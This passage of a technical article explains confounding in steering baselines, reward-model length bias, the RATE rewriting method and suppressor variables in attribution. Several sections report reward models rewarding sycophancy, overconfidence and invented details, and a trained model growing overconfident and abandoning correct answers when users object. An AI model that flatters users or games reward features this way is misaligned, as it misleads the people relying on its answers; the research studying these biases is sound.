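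The second row matters most for confounding. If every answer that showed the behaviour was also more formal, the real vector would include formality, and swapping the labels would remove both from the vector. A large advantage over swapped vectors therefore doesn't show whether the effect came from the behaviour or from formality.

Random directions are also a weak comparison, because in thousands of dimensions almost all of them have little overlap with the directions the network uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a function vector in a Qwen model with other directions of equal size. The function vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. Three structured comparison directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, so the function vector's effect was not specific to its task.

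Steering with a random direction can itself change a model's outputs, so it is a different baseline from no steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of outputs labelled "social" by 6.6 points. Compared with that direction, positive steering raised the rate by 23.7 points and negative steering lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, positive steering raised it by 17.1 points and negative steering lowered it by 24.4. The baseline therefore determines whether positive or negative steering appears to have the larger effect. A single random direction is not enough to show how typical the 6.6-point drop is.

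In removal experiments, the control has to delete about as much variation as the direction being tested. Liu's control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random, but a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space holds on average only 1/4,096 of the variation. The mean difference that Liu erased probably held much more, so deleting any direction with that much variation could have caused similar damage. Jiang also tried random directions that carried about as much variation as the probe's, and removing them lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%. This rules out that explanation for Jiang's networks, but it remains possible for Liu's.

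It is also worth checking that the control changed something. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction altered 42 of 50 responses but left the behaviour under study intact.

### Correcting a mean difference for covariance

A mean difference gives most weight to the feature whose average differs most between the two sets of examples, even if that feature also varies widely within each set. Suppose the sets' averages differ by 1 on the concept and by 3 on writing style, and the variances within each set are 1 and 9, respectively. The mean difference is (1, 3), so style accounts for 90% of its squared length.

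The usual correction multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-set covariance matrix. Here that means dividing each entry by its variance, which gives (1, 1/3) and lowers style's share to 10%. A milder version divides by the standard deviation instead, which gives (1, 1) and a share of 50%.

When Liu erased the corrected direction, accuracy fell by 2.1 points (*p* = 0.12), compared with 3.6 for the original direction. This suggests that some of the original loss came from variation unrelated to overthinking, but Liu did not test whether the two losses differ.

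The correction reduces the influence of features that vary a lot within each set, but it increases the influence of a feature that always accompanies the label. If style had a within-set variance of 0.01 instead of 9, dividing by it would turn the 3 into 300, and the corrected direction would be almost entirely style.

Estimating a covariance matrix also takes many examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* computed directions separately from two halves of a 100-item dataset. The two mean-difference directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, but the two directions from regularised regression, which takes covariance into account, had a similarity of only 0.29.

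A more direct solution is to balance style across the two sets of examples, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler did with negation.

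## What reward models reward once length and style are held fixed

Researchers can test a reward model by editing the text it scores instead of editing its activations. By 2023, several groups had reported that reward models gave longer responses higher scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists much of the evidence. The finding worried developers because a language model trained on such scores could learn to pad its answers.

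The correlation between reward and length depends on the responses as well as the reward model. A reward model that scores only accuracy will still give scores that correlate with length if the longer responses in the test set are more accurate. Longer responses may also answer different prompts, come from better writers or have tidier formatting.

Human preferences are ambiguous in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model judged responses by a rule that favoured the longer one. The model's choices matched people's about 57% of the time in two large collections of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. People might have preferred the longer answers for their length or for their content.

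To separate style from quality, the benchmark RM-Bench includes pairs of responses in which length and markdown formatting favour the worse one. According to Lamparth and colleagues, its top-ranked reward model picked the better response 89.0% of the time when style favoured that response, 74.7% when style was matched and 46.6% when style favoured the worse one. The last figure is below chance, which is hidden by the 70.1% average, as with the lie detectors that failed on anti-correlated data. Fixed pairs cannot show how much of the drop is due to length alone.

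### The effect of changing one attribute

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) treat the question as causal. They start with the naive estimate of the effect of an attribute, such as positive sentiment, helpfulness or being long. This estimate is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of those without it, so it also includes the influence of anything that accompanies the attribute.

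What they want instead is the average treatment effect:

*ATE* = average of [*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₀)]

Here *R* is the reward, *x* is the prompt, and *y*₁ and *y*₀ are two versions of a response that differ only in the attribute. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions. One can also average over only the responses that have the attribute, or only those that lack it. These two averages can differ, since cutting a long answer may lower the reward more than extending a short one raises it. A developer who plans to shorten a model's answers needs the average over responses that are already long.

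Reber and colleagues obtain the missing version by asking GPT-4o to rewrite each response, changing only the attribute. But GPT-4o also changes other things. For instance, it corrects typos regardless of which attribute it was asked to change.

They demonstrate the problem with film reviews from the IMDB dataset, using an attribute that should not matter: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that did, and left the other reviews alone. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change how it started, and rewrote the result to change it back. These are the rewards for two of the reviews:

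| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing the first review with its rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. This estimate is no better, because the rewrite removed the typos as well as the initial vowel.

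RATE compares the first rewrite with the second. GPT-4o wrote both, so neither has typos, and the estimate for the first review is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. For the second review, the estimate is −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 with one rewrite and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 with two. Averaged over both reviews, the estimate is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two.

### Why the second rewrite helps, and when it doesn't

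Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on features that GPT-4o leaves alone, such as the topic. The other, *e*, depends on features that GPT-4o may alter, such as spelling. For a response that has the attribute,

one rewrite = effect + *e*(original) − *e*(first rewrite)

two rewrites = effect + *e*(second rewrite) − *e*(first rewrite)

For the misspelled review, *e*(original) − *e*(first rewrite) was −2.0. If GPT-4o's incidental changes follow the same pattern in both directions, the *e* terms cancel on average when two rewrites are used.

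Reber and colleagues prove that, under two main assumptions, RATE is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of responses. The first assumption is that the incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is a sum, so the attribute has the same effect in text with typos as in text without them. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions and do not claim that every reward model meets them.

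Either assumption could fail. If GPT-4o added bullet points when lengthening an answer and removed them when shortening it, RATE would count the reward for bullet points as a reward for length. If the second assumption failed, the estimate could even have the wrong sign. Suppose cheerful wording raises the reward by 2 points in polished text but lowers it by 1 in rough text. All the rewrites are polished, so RATE would report +2 for a dataset of rough text in which the true effect is −1.

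### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words. The true effect of the first letter should stay near zero. As misspellings became more common, the naive and one-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and tested whether longer reviews scored as more positive. They selected reviews to make a series of datasets in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. If a perfect classifier scored positive reviews 1 and negative reviews 0, the naive estimate of the effect of length would rise from 0 to 1 across these datasets, even though length had no effect. The naive estimate for the actual classifier was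 also highly sensitive to the selection. The one-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate hardly changed.

A method that always returned zero would pass both tests. The third test therefore used an attribute that should have a positive effect, the helpfulness of answers in the HelpSteer dataset. Reber and colleagues strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the data. The naive estimate rose, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, with RATE's changing less. This shows that RATE's estimate is stable under this change in the data, but not that it is correct, since nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on the reward.

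### Smaller effects on real reward models

On several high-ranking reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent reward for length may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

They describe these as differences in size. They come closest to describing a change of sign with NCSOFT, a reward model whose developers had tried to remove the length bias of an earlier model, FsfairX. RATE suggested that the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and that NCSOFT may have inadvertently penalised complexity. This could mean that complexity had a negative effect on reward or just a smaller positive one.

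Reber and colleagues also print the scores of some randomly sampled responses from a third reward model, ArmoRM. Averaging those scores gives the following estimates:

| Method | Effect of length, 8 answers to ELI5 questions | Effect of positive sentiment, 10 chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | +0.014 | +0.014 |
| One rewrite | +0.019 | +0.016 |
| Two rewrites | +0.002 | +0.020 |

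The samples are tiny, but they show what the second rewrite does. One ELI5 answer was a roughly formatted list of the advantages of solid-state drives. Its score rose from 0.134 to 0.174 when GPT-4o lengthened it, and fell only to 0.163 when GPT-4o shortened it again. About three quarters of the gain therefore remained without the extra length, and probably came from tidier writing and layout. For three of the eight answers, the estimated effect of length was positive with one rewrite and negative with two. Estimates from single answers are noisy, so the negative ones are not evidence that ArmoRM penalises length.

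The sentiment column shows a weakness of the method. One response, labelled negative, described bouillabaisse in neutral terms. GPT-4o made it positive and then, asked for a negative version, called the soup "disappointing". The score fell from 0.102 to 0.051. RATE compared praise with a complaint, although the original was neither. Without that response, the estimates from one rewrite and two rewrites are both about +0.017. Reber and colleagues warn that sentiment is poorly defined in this dataset and do not list it among the datasets for their main comparison.

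The estimated effect of length also depends on how much the length changes. A rewriter that adds twenty words will usually produce a smaller effect than one that adds two hundred. If GPT-4o's long and short versions differ less in length than the original responses did, RATE's estimate will be lower for that reason too. Dividing the change in reward by the change in length would make the two methods easier to compare.

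### Length bias in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in particular positions.

This fits with RATE's lower estimates, because an effect can be smaller than the naive figure without being zero. In a similar measurement on one older and four recent reward models, Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt with a small Llama model and computed the correlation between length and reward. The average absolute correlation was 0.316 when they pooled responses to all the general instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, and 0.103 among responses to the same prompt. Some of that drop may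 arise because responses to one prompt vary less in length, but differences between prompts probably explain much of it.

The correlation among responses to the same prompt matters more for training, because developers use reward models to compare those responses, either to pick the best of several or during reinforcement learning. Even a weak preference for length can have a large effect when training repeatedly selects for it.

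A bias can also reverse rather than disappear. One of the recent reward models gave slightly lower scores to longer responses to the same prompt, with a correlation of −0.061 between length and score. Lamparth and colleagues report that Fein and colleagues saw reversed length bias in recent reward models, which then did worse at ranking correct but wordy maths answers above short incorrect ones. They attribute the reversal to developers balancing length in the training data.

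### A correction that reversed the bias

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published calibration method that fits a curve for reward against length across many responses, then subtracts the curve from each score. On AlpacaEval it cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, apparently a success. The correlations among responses to the same prompt were very different:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
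|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, three of the four recent reward models switched from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the preference for longer responses grew stronger in all four.

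The omitted-variable formula suggests why. The pooled slope is *β* + *γδ*, where *β* is the slope among responses to the same prompt and *γδ* comes from differences between prompts. Subtracting the pooled line from the scores leaves a slope of *β* − (*β* + *γδ*) = −*γδ* within each prompt. For example, if the slope is 0.1 within prompts and 0.5 pooled, the corrected within-prompt slope is −0.4. The method subtracts a curve instead of a line, but it has the same problem.

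In maths, hard problems could lead to longer solutions and more wrong answers, which would make the pooled slope negative. Subtracting a negative slope would leave the reward model favouring length, as happened here. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Calibration had mixed effects on the responses selected. On AlpacaEval, responses chosen after calibration had length-adjusted win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against those chosen before it. On maths problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of the responses chosen by the Allen reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

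A method from Fein and colleagues avoided the large reversals. It estimates a direction in the reward model's activations from long and short responses *to the same prompt*, then projects it out. All five correlations on AlpacaEval moved towards zero without changing sign. This supports the explanation above, though the two methods also differ in other ways. Four of the five reward models then chose better responses on AlpacaEval, but the Allen model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons, fewer than with the calibration.

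### Padding and useful detail

Before removing a length effect, a developer needs to decide which part of it is a mistake. An answer can be longer because it repeats itself or because it includes a step the reader needed. A good reward model should often reward the added step but not the repetition.

If formal responses merely happen to be longer, length confounds a test of whether a reward model rewards an attribute such as formal style, and comparing responses of equal length is reasonable. In a test of whether the model rewards helpfulness, however, some of the extra length may be the explanation that made a response helpful. Length is then a mediator, and holding it fixed would remove part of the effect.

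RATE's estimate for length combines the effects of padding and added detail, because GPT-4o can't lengthen an answer without adding something. In the solid-state drive example, the longer version explained each advantage that the original had only named. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests a narrower change, adding redundant phrases to a concise answer while preserving its other meaningful features. A reward model could give no credit for padding and still score well-explained answers higher, so the two experiments need not agree.

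The relation between length and reward may also be nonlinear. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues) for the finding that reward rises with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then flattens. That would make sense if the first few sentences add most of the information. A study comparing 50-token answers with 100-token ones could then find a strong length effect, and a study of longer answers could find almost none.

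Indiscriminately removing the effect of length can make reward models less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues describe a comparison of two earlier remedies, one that balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data and one that separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the correlation between length and reward, but the resulting models matched human preferences less often overall and failed more than twice as often on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer.

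Holding length fixed does not remove other errors either. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) gives an example of a reward model scoring a response higher when it had extra spaces between the words. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of Skywork Llama 8B that used rewrites of unchanged length. The reward model favoured 10 of the 17 attributes tested, including invented quotations and made-up supporting details, even though a language-model judge rated them undesirable.

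### What a length penalty did in training

Lamparth and colleagues then trained a small Llama model against Skywork Llama 8B using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. They trained four models with no length penalty, four with a penalty of 4 reward points per 100 tokens, and four with a penalty of 8.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
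| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-ended factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Responses became shorter, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the models trained with the largest penalty answered fewer open questions correctly, stated more confidence in their answers and were worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Training without a penalty changed these measures little, so the penalty caused these changes in this setup.

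Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They argue that once longer answers no longer earned more reward, training pushed the model towards confidence, another feature that reward models favour. The length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedges make answers longer.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. Accuracy dropped by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored the more confident responses higher after accounting for length. The penalty may have harmed open-ended answers in some other way, and the extra confidence may have been a minor side effect. The experiment covers one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

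Their mathematical argument is more general. Suppose each response has three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, but only quality matters. The developer trains a language model to raise the reward while limiting how far it moves from its starting point, with *β* now setting the strength of that limit. If the starting model's features follow a normal distribution with variances of 1, removing the reward for length changes average quality by

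−(covariance of length and quality) / *β*

Quality rises by 0.5/*β* if longer responses from the starting model tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5 between length and quality, and falls by the same amount if they tend to be better, with a covariance of +0.5. The change in confidence follows the same formula, using the covariance between length and confidence.

The reward model, the correction and any fixed set of test responses can be identical whether the correction would help or harm the trained model, so a benchmark that scores only those responses can't show which will happen. To find out, developers have to train the language model with the corrected scores, or at least use them to select from its responses, and then measure quality and the other features.

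### The reversal between length and sycophancy

An earlier abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* described a link between length and sycophancy "whose direction reverses under human–LLM judge disagreement". The revised paper no longer makes this claim, and its detailed results do not support it.

The data are 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every post, so a response that sides with the poster counts as sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues compared two labels with the length of each response. For the endorsement label, a language-model judge decided whether the response endorsed the poster's behaviour. The verdict label came from asking the same model separately whether the poster was at fault.

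Neither label is a human judgement of the response. The Reddit users only determined which posts were in the sample, so comparing the two labels cannot show how human and model judges differ. The comparison is also observational, because nobody varied length or sycophancy.

| Analysis | Sycophantic verdict, difference in characters | Endorsing response, difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for model only | +9.3 | −73.3 |
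| Accounting for model and post | −15.0 | −124.5 |
| Both labels in one regression | +16.7 | −128.7 |

Endorsing responses were clearly shorter, perhaps because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. The first two figures for the verdict label are indistinguishable from zero. Unlike the first two, the third compares responses that have the same endorsement label but different verdicts. It is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 32.5.

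The change from −15.0 to +16.7 is expected when two labels overlap. The omitted-variable formula gives the same change if a sycophantic verdict makes an endorsing response about 25 percentage points more likely, since 16.7 + (−128.7)(0.246) = −15.0. When endorsement is left out, the verdict partly stands in for it, and the verdict's coefficient is negative because endorsing responses are shorter.

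If the association is causal, a length penalty could favour sycophantic responses. In the training experiment, the model abandoned 58% of its initially correct answers when a user objected if it was trained without a penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Averaged over these five features, the correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model. The averages do not establish that the sign differs between humans and the model for length or for sycophancy individually.

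## Attribution weights whose sign differs from the feature's own association

In the sycophancy data, the coefficient for one label changed sign when a second, overlapping label entered the regression. The weights a trained model gives its input features can change sign in the same way, and so can the attribution scores researchers derive from those weights. A model may even give a large negative weight to a feature that has no association with the outcome.

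The two-number activation used earlier to compare a probe with a mean difference is an example. In more general terms, *s* is a signal, *d* is an unrelated disturbance, and a model has to predict *y = s* from two measurements:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

The best linear model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which cancels the disturbance and gives *x*₂ a weight of −1. Because *x*₂ is independent of *y*, it would be wrong to read this weight as an association and conclude that *y* falls as *x*₂ rises.

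Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects each reading for the patient's age. The model therefore gives age a nonzero weight, although age alone does not predict the disease.

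### When two positive correlations give a negative weight

Most features are neither pure signal nor pure disturbance. Take two features and an outcome, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The least-squares weight on the second feature is

*w*₂ = (*r*<sub>y2</sub> − *r*<sub>y1</sub> *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

where *r*<sub>y1</sub> and *r*<sub>y2</sub> are the features' correlations with the outcome and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. This is the omitted-variable formula rearranged. Suppose the correlations with the outcome are 0.6 and 0.2, and the features have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Then

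*w*₁ = (0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.75

*w*₂ = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.25

Both signs of *x*₂ are correct. Cases with a higher *x*₂ tend to have a higher *y* because they also tend to have a higher *x*₁, but among cases with the same *x*₁, those with a higher *x*₂ tend to have a lower *y*. Adding *x*₂ raises the explained variance from 36% to 40%, so a model trained to predict well will use it.

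If both features correlate with the outcome in the same direction, the weaker feature's weight changes sign when *r*₁₂ exceeds the ratio of the weaker correlation to the stronger, which here is 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33.

### Frequency and predictability in phrases with "up"

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) encountered this problem in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, while studying whether models store phrases such as "pick up" as single units. They trained probes to recognise "up", then applied them to "up" after a verb. A lower probe score means the model represents this "up" less like the standalone word. They regressed the score on the phrase's log frequency and its predictability, measured as the log-odds that "up" follows the verb.

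In all four text models, more frequent phrases scored lower, as we would expect if the models store them as units. A further check used the speech-recognition model Whisper, with a probe also trained on words that contain the sound, such as "couple". For Whisper's decoder, which produces the transcript, the frequency coefficient was −0.09 on its own and +0.05 with predictability added to the regression.

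The published correlations for this case are −0.022 between frequency and the score, −0.129 between predictability and the score, and 0.306 between the two predictors. The ratio is 0.022/0.129 = 0.17, which is below 0.306, so the sign should change. The full formula confirms it:

(−0.022 − (−0.129)(0.306)) / (1 − 0.306²) = 0.0175/0.906 = +0.019

This is a standardised coefficient from a simpler regression, so only its sign is comparable with the +0.05.

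The variance inflation factor, the usual check for correlated predictors, was only 1.10 here, while analysts typically start to worry at 5 or 10. It measures how much the correlation between predictors increases the variance of a coefficient. With two predictors it is 1/(1 − *r*₁₂²), which does not include either predictor's correlation with the outcome. For the same decoder and a probe trained only on the standalone word, the factor was also 1.10, but the correlations with the score were −0.079 and −0.193, so the numerator was −0.020 and the sign did not change.

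The inequality can also flag a reversal where there is none. The table marks two rows for Whisper's encoder as sign flips, but in those rows the two correlations with the score have opposite signs, and the full formula gives no reversal. Houghton and colleagues also find no reversal by fitting frequency alone.

The researchers conclude that adding predictability hid a real negative effect of frequency in the decoder. The evidence is thin, because both 95% intervals include zero (−0.18 to 0.01 without predictability and −0.11 to 0.22 with it). The effect of frequency might look negative without predictability only because frequent phrases are more predictable. The researchers reject this explanation because the two estimates disagree, but the estimates would disagree under either explanation.

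The two coefficients also measure different things. Predictability is the log of the phrase's count minus the log of the verb's count without "up". If two phrases are equally predictable and one is ten times as frequent, its verb must also be ten times as frequent without "up". The joint coefficient therefore compares common verbs with rare ones, while the coefficient on its own compares common phrases with rare ones.

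A better-supported reversal in the study concerns predictability. In the largest of three small text models, its coefficient was −0.14 with a probe trained on the standalone word and +0.14 with a probe also trained on words such as "cup", and both intervals exclude zero. With the second probe, predictability alone was almost uncorrelated with the score. Since frequency had a negative effect, the formula would give predictability a small positive weight, as it does for a pure suppressor. But suppression can't explain the coefficient of −0.87 in the middle-sized model, where predictability was also nearly uncorrelated with the score.

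### Converting weights into patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows how to recover associations from a model's weights. Brain researchers often trained classifiers on many sensors at once and took large weights as evidence of where the relevant brain activity was. That inference can be wrong, and a surgeon who relied on it might cut in the wrong place.

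The weights are a filter in the sense introduced earlier, and the conversion turns them into the matching pattern. In the opening example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because *s* is present only in *x*₁. For a model with one output, the conversion is

*a* = Σ*w* / (variance of the output)

where *w* is the filter, *a* is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of Σ*w* is the covariance between one feature and the model's output.

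If *s* and *d* both have a variance of 1, then *x*₁ has a variance of 2, *x*₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The conversion gives

*x*₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

*x*₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

Multiplying the pattern by the inverse of Σ gives back the filter, apart from its scale. In the example with weights of 0.75 and −0.25, Σ*w* is 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.6 for *x*₁ and 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.2 for *x*₂, which are the original correlations. Σ*w* always recovers these correlations when the weights come from least squares, because the prediction error is uncorrelated with every feature.

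Ranking features by the size of their weights does not avoid the problem. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other has 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. Weights are proportional to patterns only when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If uncorrelated features have different variances, the signs still agree but the relative sizes do not.

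### Reading the weights of a linear probe

A probe's weights are also a filter. Because the coordinates of an activation are usually correlated, a negative weight on a coordinate does not mean that the coordinate falls when the property is present. A researcher can check whether it does by running the probe on a representative set of activations and computing the covariance between each coordinate and the probe's score. The result depends on the dataset, since changing the prompts can change the covariances while the probe's weights stay the same.

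*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the disturbance. If the disturbance changes direction, the weights have to change too, even if the signal stays the same.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers. They made pairs of images, one with a known concept, such as a timestamp, and one without, and recorded how the activations changed. They compared that change with a linear classifier's weights and with the pattern, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between the two mean activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer in direction to the true change than the weights were. The weights separated the two sets of images better, which is what the classifier was trained to do.

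Using a probe's weights instead of the pattern as a concept's direction can reverse a conclusion about the network. Researchers sometimes test whether a concept raises an output by taking the dot product of the concept's direction and the output's gradient. Suppose the concept moves an activation by (1, 0) and the output is the first coordinate minus the second, so the concept raises the output by 1. If a strong disturbance runs along (0.8, −0.6), the probe's weights will point roughly along (0.6, 0.8), at right angles to the disturbance. The test then gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the concept appears to lower the output. Using the pattern, (1, 0), gives 1, which has the correct sign.

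However, the pattern is a mean difference, so it also includes any other feature correlated with the label. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) raises this problem for both kinds of concept direction, which can become entangled when the concepts are correlated in the training data.

### Attribution methods on data with a known suppressor

Attribution methods are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the right answer. For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) therefore built 100 datasets of 8 × 8 images. The signal that determined the class appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a disturbance in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The right half contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use its upper corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

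They trained linear classifiers and measured how well each attribution method ranked the signal pixels above the others. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The pattern and three related methods approached an AUROC of 1. LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off around 0.6. SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over the possible orders of adding features, fell in between. The shuffling methods gave much less importance to the lower-left corner, which held only signal, than to the upper-right corner, which held only disturbance.

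The benchmark favours the pattern by design. It counts a pixel as important only if the pixel is associated with the class, and the pattern estimates that association. The result is still useful because many people read attribution maps as if they showed associations.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues then derived formulas for a problem with two features. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations, partial dependence plots and two ways of removing a feature (shuffling it or setting its weight to zero) all assigned the suppressor nonzero importance. The pattern, a measure called FIRM and marginal plots assigned it zero. So did one version of Shapley values based on explained variance, but only when calculated from a single model. When a model was refitted for each set of features,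 as the original method requires, the suppressor again received nonzero importance.

The opening example shows where the methods differ. Let *s* and *d* be normally distributed with variance 1. For an input with *s* = 0 and *d* = 2, both features equal 2 and the model's output is 0.

| Method | Credit to *x*₁ | Credit to *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −1 |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | +2 | −2 |
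| SHAP, correlation between features kept | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Marginal plot | +1 | 0 |

The second row combines *x*₂ = 2 with typical values of *x*₁, which average 0, so the average output is −2. A marginal plot uses the values of *x*₁ that occur when *x*₂ is 2. They average 2, so the output averages 0.

The third row shows that SHAP can give the suppressor a nonzero attribution even when it keeps the correlation. If we know only that *x*₁ is 2, the expected output is 1. Learning that *x*₂ is also 2 lowers it to 0, and SHAP gives *x*₂ half of that drop. This comparison holds *x*₁ fixed, and *x*₁ is a collider because both *s* and *d* affect it.

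### Methods that try to remove the suppressor's credit

Martin and Haufe (2026) address the collider in *cc-Shapley*. In their example, doctors test for diabetes by measuring blood glucose in patients who have eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Of these patients, 15% have diabetes, regardless of how much carbohydrate they ate.

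Suppose a patient's blood glucose reading is 125. By Bayes' rule, the patient has a 96% chance of diabetes after eating 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, but a 3% chance after eating 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative relevance, as if eating more of them protected against diabetes.

Their method replaces "patients whose glucose is 125" with "patients whose glucose somebody has set to 125". We can't infer anything about a patient's breakfast or diabetes from a reading set this way, so carbohydrates get an attribution of zero. The method needs a causal diagram, which can't be derived from the data.

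A simpler remedy is to assess each feature alone, but this misses features that matter only in combination. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent coin tosses scored +1 or −1 and *y* is their product, neither predicts *y* alone but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe print this example with scores of 0 and 1, for which it fails: *y* then averages 0.5 when *x*₁ is 1 and 0 when *x*₁ is 0.)

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation to the model around one input. It then computes the covariance between each feature and the approximation's output, giving more weight to training examples near that input. In a simulation with a nonlinear suppressor, LIME, SHAP and gradients assigned substantial importance to the suppressor, while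 PatternLocal assigned it almost none. PatternLocal also performed best on a benchmark of images with correlated backgrounds.

The paper's proof that the suppressor gets exactly zero credit uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving nearby examples more weight weakens the correlations that make the credit cancel. In the opening example, suppose an example's weight falls off with distance as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The covariances with the output are then 0.4 for *x*₁ and −0.2 for *x*₂, so the suppressor gets half as much credit as the real signal. With a very narrow curve, the ratio of the covariances returns to that of the original weights. A wide neighbourhood avoids this problem but describes the model less locally.

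*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines another remedy, which is to make the features uncorrelated before training. Weights and associations then agree, but the new features may be mixtures of the old ones. In the opening example, the usual symmetric transformation replaces *x*₂ with (3*x*₂ − *x*₁)/√5. This new feature contains some of *s*, so the second position in an attribution map still gets half as much credit as the first, with a negative sign.

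### Whether crediting the suppressor is a mistake

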